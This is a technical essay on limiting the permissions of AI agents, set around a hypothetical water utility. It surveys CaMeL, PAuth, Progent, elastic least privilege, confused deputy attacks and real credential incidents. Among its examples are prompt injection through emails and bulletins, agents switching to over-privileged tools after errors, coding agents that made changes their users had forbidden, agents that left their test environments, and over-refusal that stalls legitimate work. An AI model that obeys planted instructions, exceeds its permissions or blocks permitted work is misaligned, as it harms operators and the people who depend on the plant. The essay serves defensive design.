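CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Suppose an engineer asks the maintenance agent to find the pump supplier's latest bulletin and order a test of the pump it mentions. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the bulletin, extracts a pump number and creates a test job for that pump. A separate model with no tools reads the bulletin and returns the number.

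If the bulletin contains a hidden instruction to raise the chlorine, it has no effect because the program has no step that requests a setpoint. The bulletin can still supply the wrong pump number, so CaMeL tracks where each value came from and lets the operator restrict how the program uses values from untrusted sources. For example, a rule could reject a pump number from an email unless the pump is on the utility's own list of pumps due for testing.

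This protection works only if the plan can be written in advance, which is impossible when the task is to follow a to-do list that nobody has opened yet. Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and affects how well it completes tasks, though CaMeL is a rival to their own system.

### PAuth: permissions derived from the task

Some permissions depend on values that nobody knows when the task begins. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, give the example of paying a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. The correct amount depends on what Citi reports, so no fixed limit can express it. Their system, PAuth, handles the payment as follows:

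1. The user submits the task, and both banks receive it.
2. Each bank uses a language model to translate the task into the calls it should expect. Chase expects one payment to Citi, equal to the reported balance divided by four.
3. Citi reports a balance of $400 in a signed "envelope", which records where the value came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $100. Chase verifies the envelope, checks the amount against its expected call and accepts.

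If the agent asked for $101, or named another recipient, Chase would refer the request to the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and on 634 harmful calls that changed amounts, substituted tools or skipped conditions. PAuth accepted every task and blocked every harmful call. But 100 tasks are too few to rule out occasional wrong refusals. A system that wrongly refused 2% of tasks would still accept all 100 about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

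PAuth also depends on demanding assumptions: the task is unambiguous, the user reviews it carefully, and each service's model translates it correctly. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to lead to unnecessary questions for the user, because PAuth denies anything unexpected. Each service must also be able to interpret tasks and verify signatures. The water utility could add this to its setpoint gateway, but probably not to an old dosing controller. Signing also would not correct a wrong reading from a fouled chlorine sensor.

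### The cost of wrong refusals

A small error rate can stop many long tasks. If a system wrongly refuses a proportion *r* of valid calls, and the refusals are independent, a task of *n* calls finishes without a refusal with probability

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

For *r* = 2%, the results are:

| Calls in the task | Tasks that finish without a refusal |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

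A check that wrongly refuses 2% of valid calls interrupts about a third of 20-call tasks. For 95% of those tasks to finish uninterrupted, it could wrongly refuse at most about one valid call in 390.

Refusals are unlikely to be fully independent. If the policy writer forgot a tool, every task that uses it will fail and the others will be unaffected. With the same 2% of calls refused, as many as 98% of 20-call tasks could finish if the refusals all fall in the same few tasks, or as few as 60% if no task has more than one. Independent refusals give a result near the bottom of that range.

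*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test of a gateway that let a banking agent pay only known payees. The gateway blocked seven calls that attackers had induced, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks per condition, so the size of the drop is not a reliable estimate. Both models tested had resisted every attack without the gateway, so its only effect on the outcome in this test was to stop legitimate work.

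When a third of an agent's tasks stall, operators widen its permissions because that is the quickest remedy. They replace "pump 4" with "any pump", or "known payees" with "anyone". Staff see the benefit the same day, but the added risk may go unnoticed for years. A better remedy is to find out which rule caused the refusals and change only that rule, but this requires someone who understands both the policy and the work.

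### The cost of asking a person

The operator could keep the permissions narrow and have a person approve the exceptions. Suppose the water utility's agent does 50 tasks a day with 20 calls each, and a careful approval takes 30 seconds. Approving all 1,000 calls would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, so the agent would need a full-time supervisor. This workload grows in proportion to the number of agents.

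Asking only about changes to the policy takes much less time. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval. If each of the agent's calls led to one update, the utility would spend half an hour a day reviewing 60 expansions.

Even 60 requests a day may be too many for careful review. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer would see a harmful one about every 17 days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues argue that users cannot realistically verify a stream of low-level calls and therefore turn on automatic approval. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite an Anthropic post from March 2026 reporting that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. A better test would measure how often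 people approve requests known to be harmful.

An engineer can also judge a request like "raise chlorine from 1.1 to 1.2 because the flow has doubled" but will struggle with a list of twenty changed rules. As with the gateway's checks, the explanation should come from the plant's own records, not from the agent.

### Do agents use broad permissions sparingly?

An operator who widens permissions relies on the agent to use no more of them than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any of the six can complete the task, but three have much more power than it requires. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, which bypasses the usual checks.

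The less powerful tools return a temporary error at first, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three less powerful ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Errors made agents much less careful. GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 scenarios. It started with a powerful tool in only 5 of these, switched to one after trying a single weaker tool in 13, and switched after trying two weaker tools in 35. The errors had nothing to do with permissions, but an agent might react similarly if a policy blocked a narrow tool by mistake, and switch to a broader one.

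Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. This training made one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, far more likely to refuse such requests, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%, which is still too high for an operator to rely on the training. Withholding the powerful tool is safer when a narrower one can do the job.

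### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a compromise between broad permissions and constant requests for approval. Under "elastic least privilege", an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit its owner has set. Each borrowed permission expires automatically, and while it lasts, it uses up a budget that refills slowly. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions.

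The price depends on the power of the permissions and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. In the main example, an agent may never combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. If it already has a fraction *φ* of the combination, and the borrowed permissions have weights *w*, then

cost per minute = Σ*w* ÷ (1 − *φ*).

Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. A coding agent that has seen untrusted comments has one of the three elements, so reading code uses 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public project adds a second element, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 12 units a minute. These figures leave out the extra units added for repeated requests. The system refuses any request that would add the third element, however many units the agent has left.

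The agent can see these prices and return permissions early. In the proposal's worked example, an agent spends 93 units if it borrows read access to the code first, borrows write access only when it is ready to make a change, and then returns both. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240 units.

The ban on certain combinations of access applies to everything the agent has had access to since its session began, including access it has given back. The water utility could use this to prevent an agent from having access to both outside email and setpoint requests in the same session, much as Biba's low-water-mark rule would.

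The budget limits how much extra authority an agent can hold and for how long, but an agent can do serious damage in seconds. In a simulated attack, a hijacked agent gained access to eight private code repositories before its budget ran out. The ban on the forbidden combination, not the budget, stopped it from publishing them. The simulation only illustrates the design, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa leave open whether agents would respond to the prices.

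In a follow-up experiment, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. They labelled each tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10, but set no budget and did not enforce the labels. They also tested a written instruction to use the least privilege and to retry failed tools. Qwen3.5-397B had the largest gain in safely completed tasks.

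| Information given to Qwen3.5-397B | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

The labels halved how often the model used a powerful tool early but hardly changed how often it used one eventually. The model usually tried all three weaker tools once and then switched to a powerful one, although each weaker tool would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the model to retry. Even with both the labels and the instruction, the model used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

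Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely used a powerful tool, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually stopped and reported the errors. For a water plant, stopping is better than using a powerful tool unnecessarily, but somebody then has to do the work. Results for individual models also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of over-privileged choices was 12.9% in this experiment and 55.9% in the original study.

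### Who writes the policy?

All these systems need someone to decide what a task requires. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that writing Progent's policies by hand is prone to error, even with tools that check them for mistakes.

*NOMOS* (2026) shows how such errors matter in tests of a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. The checks reduced the rate of harmful calls that counted as successful attacks to 1.4% or less in each of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. One of the remaining attacks added a calendar event because the check was weaker than the written rule behind it. Another emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which no written rule forbade. Attackers also diverted some payments to known payees, but the benchmark did not count these as successful attacks.

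A model can write a separate policy for each task, but an attacker may then try to influence the model. The critique of Progent also objects that Progent's policy updates depend on a model to filter out malicious text. In Progent's May 2026 version, the solver sends every expansion of permissions for approval, even when an attacker has misled the model. This partly answers the objection, though the approver can still make a mistake.

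The solver offers no protection if the original task is malicious. Progent and PAuth both assume an honest task, and CaMeL also builds its plan from the user's request. Suppose an engineer pastes a supplier's bulletin into a request and writes, "Please do what this recommends." If the bulletin recommends 1.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre, a policy derived from the request will allow 1.6. A malicious employee could get the same result by typing the number, and in both cases the policy would match the task accurately.

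A policy derived from a task should therefore only narrow a fixed outer limit that the task cannot change. The agent should be able to make only the calls that both the limit and the policy allow, so a manipulated task can loosen the policy but cannot give the agent calls outside the limit. Progent supports this with general policies that take priority over those for individual tasks. At the water utility, the setpoint gateway's band from 0.8 to 1.6 is a fixed limit of this kind.

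This also determines which policy to use in the containment test. An operator who trusts everyone who can set a task may calculate the worst case from the narrower limit, provided that no later text can widen it. An operator who has to consider malicious employees or pasted emails should use *F*. Task-specific permissions still make harm less likely in that case, but they do not reduce the worst case.

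The fixed limit also has to apply across tasks. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions is one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. The gateway's band already limits the setpoint across all tasks. The work-order service has no comparable limit, so a manipulated task could produce a policy that allows any job the supervisory server can run.

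## Why can authorised access do harm across a boundary that works?

An access rule specifies who may perform which operation on which object. At the water utility, one rule lets the maintenance agent, acting for an engineer, request changes to the chlorine setpoint. The gateway checks each request against this rule and then checks the requested value. It doesn't check the purpose of the change, so it can work as designed and still accept a harmful request.

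Tran and colleagues add that access control takes little account of how sensitive the data is, what the requester did earlier and who will receive the information next. Engineers can fill some of these gaps by using other systems to record an agent's history and where it sends data. An agent's purpose is harder to establish, because a hijacked agent can state a false one.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription because it needs the subscription to process invoices and notices it is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign contracts. An employee would probably recognise the new commitment and ask a manager. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent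 approval for new commitments. The payment system can enforce this only if it can distinguish renewals from invoices, which it can't do if both arrive as a $200 payment to an approved vendor.

An access decision can also be out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that initial approval. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can then use account functions that should require a new check each time. Weak segmentation lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every request would prevent the use of outdated permissions, but the checks could still ignore what each request is for.

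### Counting what an agent can reach

An engineer can work out an agent's reach by drawing a graph with a point for each system and an arrow wherever one system can send requests to another. The firewall lets the maintenance agent's host send packets to three systems outside its zone. Through the way those systems handle its requests, the agent can reach three more.

| Steps from the agent | Systems added | Reason | Total |
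|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Archive copy, work-order service, setpoint gateway | The agent's host can connect to them | 3 |
| 2 | Job queue, supervisory server | The work-order service adds jobs to the queue, and the gateway sends setpoints to the server | 5 |
| 3 | Dosing controller | The supervisory server writes to it | 6 |

The agent can change five of these six systems and can only read the sixth, the archive copy. Its reach in the strict sense is therefore five systems, which is the more useful count for tracing damage. OpenAI's broader term, "reachable surface", also includes data that an agent can read, so it covers all six systems and is more useful for tracing leaks.

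None of this breaks a firewall rule. Each connection starts from a machine that is allowed to make it, and the agent's own packets never enter the control zone. An auditor who reads only the rules for the agent's host will find three destinations and miss the dosing controller.

The graph also shows two routes to that controller. One goes through the setpoint gateway, which accepts only values from 0.8 to 1.6 milligrams per litre. The other goes through the work-order service and the job queue, where nothing limits the chlorine level. The supervisory server can write to every controller in the zone, so a job to recalibrate the dosing controller could change the chlorine level without passing through the gateway. The worst case depends on the least restricted route, so the gateway's limits do not contain the agent unless the engineers also restrict the jobs.

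OpenAI suggests looking for an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If a job needs a technician, the technician makes that decision, but nobody makes it for jobs that the supervisory server runs automatically.

Firewall rules alone are not enough to draw the graph. To draw the arrow from the job queue to the supervisory server, someone has to know that the server runs some jobs by itself. Software can calculate reach across a large plant, but it needs an accurate description of each service.

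### The confused deputy

The supervisory server has far more authority than the agent whose jobs it runs. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a program in a similar position at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program was a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could keep statistics there, but the same directory held the billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

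The operating system's check was correct, since the compiler had permission to write in that directory. But the compiler's authority came from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and it had no way to specify which one to use. Hardy also notes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when someone later gave the compiler permission to write to the directory.

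The system's developers added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, until Hardy's last written version contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". He came to prefer capabilities, which identify an object and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would give the compiler one for the output file, and the compiler would have its own for the statistics file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it, because a file name alone would carry no authority.

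The water utility's job queue has the same weakness as the original compiler. A work order names a piece of equipment, and the supervisory server carries out the order with its own permissions. The engineers could instead require each job to carry a capability that the agent received for its task. A job carrying a capability to test pump 4 would let the server run that test but not recalibrate the dosing controller.

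Capabilities help less when the agent is the confused deputy. A compiler has fixed code, so its programmers can make it always use the customer's capability for the customer's output. A language model chooses as it runs which tool to use and on whose behalf, and an outsider's text can influence that choice. An agent that holds one capability from an engineer and another from the utility might use either to follow instructions in an email.

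In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk developed what they describe as the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in a language-based setting. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which Biba's rules also protect. This connection is useful for agents because the harm often begins when untrusted text influences a trusted action.

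The Australian Signals Directorate applies the term "confused deputy" to a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at first deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust its output and actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully written requests. The attacker can use the agent to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

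The attacker didn't have to break into the financial systems, because a tool that nobody considered important was enough. Trust between agents can spread the damage further. If a payment agent accepts every contract that the procurement agent approves, an attacker who controls the procurement agent can also influence payments. The organisation should therefore assess a tool by the authority of all the agents that act on its output, even if the tool itself has little authority.

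### When an agent becomes a conduit

The procurement agent could pass information between email, contracts and payments even if the organisation had kept those systems on separate networks. In ISA/IEC 62443 terms, it acted as a conduit. An engineer looking for conduits on a network diagram could easily miss it, because the information passes through the agent's memory and no cable joins the systems.

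The water utility's engineers accurately listed email from anyone under one conduit and the agent's setpoint requests under another. But the same agent reads the email and writes the requests, so a stranger can influence the chlorine level by sending an email. An assessor who examines each conduit separately could approve both without considering this route.

A new permission can open a route into a protected zone without anyone noticing. Suppose the safety team keeps the trip's calibration records on a server in the safety zone, and opens a connection so that the agent can update them. The team reviews the connection and reasonably decides that the risk is small. Nobody considers the agent's access to email, because another team approved it a year earlier. An email from the internet can now influence the agent's updates to records in a zone that the original design had closed to all incoming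 traffic.

If an agent can read and write in *n* zones, it can carry information from any of them to any other, so the number of possible routes is

*n*(*n* − 1).

An agent with access to two zones creates 2 routes between them, one in each direction. Access to three zones creates 6 routes, and access to four creates 12. Adding a fourth zone therefore adds six routes, though the team that approved it may think it has approved only one connection.

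Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on real agents and found that most involved a failure to control information flow, while fewer involved excessive permissions. Removing unnecessary permissions is not enough, because an agent may need every permission it has and still connect systems that should remain separate.

To find these routes, an assessor can treat each agent as a conduit and list everything it reads beside everything it can change. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for examining how the parts of a system interact. Assessors use STPA to identify when an action would be unsafe, including when it comes too late or not at all, so they can find dangers even in a system whose parts all work correctly.

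Dividing the work among several agents can remove some routes. The directorate suggests separate roles, such as a "reader" and an "actuator" that makes changes. But if the reader can send free text to the actuator, an outsider's instructions can still reach it. Restricting the message to a pump number, as in the CaMeL example, leaves much less room for such instructions.

### A rule against dangerous combinations

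The ban on certain combinations in elastic least privilege resembles two rules from 2025. One is in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Simon Willison, 2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to send the private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

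The water utility's agent satisfies Willison's rule because it reads plant data and untrusted email but has no tool for sending information outside. An email could still make it request a harmful setpoint, so the rule does not protect against the utility's main danger.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this danger. Meta would apply its rule until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In any one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

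- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

The maintenance agent has all three properties, so Meta would require a person's approval or another reliable check. The utility could instead remove one of the properties.

| Properties kept | Change at the water utility | What could still go wrong |
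|---|---|---|
| B and C | The agent stops processing untrusted email | It trusts a fouled sensor, or an employee misuses it |
| A and B | A person approves every change | The person approves a harmful one |
| A and C | The agent loses access to plant systems and data | It damages the office records it can still change |

Meta acknowledges that its rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also depends on what an operator considers sensitive. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of "changing state" because his own rule covered only data theft. He then objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to anything sensitive.

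This objection matters at the water utility, where a manager might class the work-order service as an ordinary office application. An agent limited to email and work orders would then comply with Meta's rule, even though a malicious email could make it order a damaging pump test. For an agent that can affect plant equipment, the operator should require approval whenever A and C are both present.

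Meta's rule applies within a single session, so several agents can also recreate the dangerous combination together. Suppose one agent reads email and plant data and writes a daily summary, and another reads the summary and requests setpoints. If the operator treats the summary as trusted, each agent has only two of the properties, but an instruction in an email can still reach the second agent through the summary. To prevent this, the operator has to treat anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted, as Biba's low-water-mark rule does.

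Rules like these are inconvenient, but filters have performed badly against determined attackers. Willison reports that *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules). Attackers who could adapt over many attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most of them had reported success rates near zero. Human attackers defeated all 12. Withholding a permission doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so wording the attack more cleverly doesn't help the attacker get around it.

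### Harm inside the permitted range

Even if the utility kept all untrusted text away from its agent, the agent could still make mistakes. The gateway accepts a chlorine setpoint of 0.8 milligrams per litre on any day, but whether that value is safe depends on the water that day.

Chlorine reacts with organic matter, so its concentration falls as the water travels to customers. A simple model of this is

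*C*(*t*) = *C*₀e^(−*kt*),

where *C*₀ is the concentration at the plant, *t* is the time in hours and *k* is the rate at which chlorine disappears. Suppose the water takes 24 hours to reach the furthest customer, and the utility wants at least 0.2 milligrams per litre to remain. As an illustration, let *k* be 0.02 per hour in ordinary water and 0.07 after a storm has washed soil into the river.

| Setpoint (mg/L) | Left after 24 hours, ordinary water | Left after 24 hours, after the storm |
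|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

After the storm, the utility needs a setpoint of about 1.1. If the agent relies on last week's water tests, it may lower the setpoint from 1.0 to 0.8 in two steps. The gateway accepts both requests, the high-chlorine trip does not act, and the furthest customers receive water with too little chlorine. Even a setpoint of 1.0 is slightly too low for this water, but if the agent leaves it there, the gateway has no request to check.

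Changing the band does not fully solve the problem. A lower limit of 1.1 would prevent the harm after this storm but would force the utility to use more chlorine than it needs on ordinary days. A worse storm, with a *k* of 0.10, would require a setpoint of about 2.2, which the gateway would reject even if an experienced engineer had approved it.

The engineers therefore have to include the condition of the water in their containment test. If *w* stands for those conditions and *W* for all the conditions the plant may face, the test becomes

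max *h*(*s*, *w*) ≤ *L*, for *s* in *S* and *w* in *W*.

The gateway can also compare requests with measurements that the agent cannot alter. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends confirming critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. At the utility, a sensor could measure organic matter in the incoming water, and the gateway could refuse any setpoint below 1.1 while the reading is high. A chlorine sensor near the furthest customer could show whether enough chlorine remains.

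These measurements have weaknesses too. By the time the distant sensor reacts, the pipes already contain a day's worth of underdosed water. The incoming sensor detects only what its designers chose to measure, so a sensor for organic matter may miss ammonia, which also uses up chlorine. The utility also needs an alarm that runs even when the agent makes no requests, so that someone notices if the setpoint stays at 1.0 after a storm.

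Two measurements protect much less if they share a cause of error. Suppose each of two sensors is wrong 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, both are wrong at the same time 0.01% of the time. If half of each sensor's faults come from a shared cause, such as a contractor who calibrates both incorrectly, both are wrong about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

The archive copy could be another shared cause of error if the gateway took its water measurements from it, because the agent already reads its plant data there. The directorate also suggests having redundant agents check each other's work. This is weaker than an independent measurement if the agents use the same model and data, because they may make the same mistake.

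### What a permitted channel can carry

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the customer prevents all unauthorised access, the program can cause harm by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner.

Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad work, apart from certifying the program. Certifying an agent's judgement is not realistic because, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain, nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly. Lampson notes that bad work at least leaves evidence in the form of wrong output. A leak usually leaves none. At a water plant, however, the evidence of bad work may appear only after customers have drunk the water.

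Lampson called the task of preventing leaks the confinement problem. It is difficult because a program may legitimately need to send its owner some information, such as a bill for its services, and the bill could convey more than the amount due. A strict format can reduce this extra information to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

The same principle applies to every message that an agent may send. If a channel permits *N* different messages, each message can carry at most

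log₂ *N* bits.

The setpoint gateway allows at most 21 values at any time: the current one and the ten nearest on either side, in steps of one hundredth. One accepted setpoint can therefore carry at most about 4.4 bits. A work order with a 500-character description can carry thousands of bits.

For the water utility, this matters more for what can enter the control zone than for secrecy. The engineers intended the work-order description for a technician. If they later add an agent to the control zone that reads descriptions and schedules jobs, a description could contain instructions for that agent. The work-order service would let those instructions through because the field accepts text.

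Lampson's complete solution is for the customer to determine everything the program puts into a permitted channel. This would defeat the purpose of an agent, whose operator wants it to decide what to write. Lampson also requires a confined program to keep no memory between uses, which would rule out many agents. If the confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that program as well. For an agent, this means extending the limits to its sub-agents and any untrusted services it uses.

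As an easier alternative, Lampson suggests limiting how much information can pass through channels that nobody intended for communication, and accepting some leakage. An operator can similarly limit an agent's permitted channels by requiring narrow message formats and capping the number of messages.

### Can a program determine what access an agent could gain?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every possible set of access rules, whether an agent could ever gain a particular permission.

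Harrison and colleagues' model records permissions in an access matrix. Each row is a user or program, each column is an object, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, can add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. In this model, a system is safe if no sequence of commands can give an unreliable user or program a particular right that it should not have.

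Their proof relies on the matrix being able to grow without limit. With suitable commands, it can simulate any computer program step by step, and the forbidden right appears only if the simulated program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no method can answer the safety question for every system.

Harrison and colleagues point out that the result does not rule out an answer for a particular system. They compare the problem to programming language grammars, where no method can determine for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can still prove that a particular one is not. They also provide a method for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they concede that such systems are not very realistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li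 later found a faulty assumption in a proof about how hard the safety question is for these restricted systems.

Other restrictions make the question much easier. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which the time needed to answer the question grows in proportion to the system's size.

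The water utility can make the question easier still by preventing the agent and the services from changing any permissions. The matrix then stays the same during a job, and an engineer can read the answer directly from it. If permissions can change but nobody can add programs or objects, the matrix has a finite number of possible states. A program could in principle check them all, but there may be too many to check in practice. With 5 programs, 6 objects and 3 rights, the matrix has 90 entries and 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, possible states. The engineers would need stricter rules or a method that avoids listing every state.

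Working out who could gain access to what is harder when agents can create sub-agents and give them permissions, because each new sub-agent adds a row to the access matrix. If the rules for passing on permissions are complicated and the number of sub-agents has no limit, there may be no general method for doing it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to prohibit unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. A fixed maximum number of sub-agents would stop the matrix from growing indefinitely.

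Safety in this sense concerns only whether a program can gain a new right. A system could meet this definition even if the agent can use a right it already has to lower the chlorine after a storm.

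## What have incidents with valid credentials shown?

Published accounts of real incidents show what people and agents have done with credentials that the receiving systems accepted. Four questions make the cases easier to compare:

1. Who held the credential?
2. Was it valid for the action?
3. Which boundary stood on the path?
4. Would a narrower permission or a firmer boundary have changed the result?

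| Case | Holder | Valid for the action? | Boundary on the path | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Outside attackers | Yes | VPN between the office and control networks | A second login factor; fewer substations per account |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Outside attackers | Yes, though the company thought the login was dead | VPN into the office network | Removing the old login, or a second factor |
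| Volt Typhoon, advisory of 2024 | Chinese state hackers | Yes, on office systems | The divide between office and control networks, still ahead of them | Separate accounts for the control network |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Thieves with copied tokens | Yes | Often only the token check | Accepting tokens only from known addresses; narrower tokens |
| Replit, 2025 | A coding agent | Yes, though its user had forbidden changes | None between test and live data | Separate databases |
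| PocketOS, 2026 | A coding agent | The system accepted it | None that anyone enforced | A narrower key; backups beyond its reach |
| Gym booking, 2026 | A customer's AI assistant | Unclear | The booking service's own rules | Checks by the service; the customer's approval |

In the first four cases, the people using the credentials had no right to them. These cases are still relevant to agents because a server that accepts a thief's request would accept the same request from an agent. But a second login factor, which would have hindered the attackers in Ukraine, does not limit an agent that uses its own login. The useful lessons for an operator of agents are mostly about how much a single account could do.

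In 2026, AI laboratories also reported agents that left their test environments, but those cases involved failed isolation rather than misused permissions, so they are evidence about a different claim.

### The Ukrainian power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within half an hour of each other, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official US account, draws on interviews by American officials with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The companies believed the attackers had acquired legitimate credentials beforehand. The attackers operated the breakers over VPNs (virtual private networks, encrypted connections for remote users), using either existing remote-administration tools or client software for the control system.

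The attackers also used malware, and early press reports blamed it for the outage. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway reject this in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016), because the malware lacked the components needed to cause an outage. It wiped computers, which delayed the repair. The power went off because the attackers themselves gave commands through the companies' own control systems.

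According to E-ISAC and SANS, application whitelisting, a popular defence that lets a computer run only approved programs, would not have prevented the outage because the attackers could use approved programs. The VPNs from the business network into the control network apparently required no second login factor, and nobody seems to have been watching the control network continuously. The attackers appear to have had access for more than six months before they acted.

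Lee, Assante and Conway recommend limiting each operator's "area of responsibility". For example, one workstation might control only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones. Some products check both the user and the workstation, and allow only actions permitted for both. The attackers disconnected 30 substations at one company, Kyivoblenergo. If each account there could control only ten substations, they would have needed at least three accounts to do the same damage.

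These attackers had months to collect credentials, so the limit might only have slowed them. It would restrict an authorised agent more firmly, because an agent with one such account could disconnect at most ten substations, whatever mistake it made or instruction it followed. The water utility has no such limit on work orders.

E-ISAC and SANS also suggest that the control software could ask an operator to confirm each action. In Ukraine, however, the attackers had taken control of the operators' workstations and locked the operators out, so the attackers could have clicked a confirmation box on the same screen. An approval step for an agent has the same weakness if the agent can operate the screen where the approval appears.

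CISA recommends that the plant's operators control remote access and limit it in time, on the model of "lock out, tag out", in which a worker locks a machine's power supply before repairing it and removes the lock afterwards. For an agent, someone at the plant would open the connection for a job and close it when the job ends. CISA also advises against relying on "read only" settings in software and recommends a data diode for users who only need to monitor.

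The companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. They were still running under constraints when the American officials published their account two months later.

### Losing the office and losing the plant

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 it stopped for five days, although investigators found no evidence that anyone had entered its control systems.

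Carmakal's *Prepared Statement* (2021) gave Congress the findings of Mandiant, the security company that investigated the intrusion at Colonial Pipeline. The earliest evidence of the intrusion was a login on 29 April with an employee's username and password, through an old VPN profile that did not require a one-time code. Eight days later, Colonial discovered the ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment.

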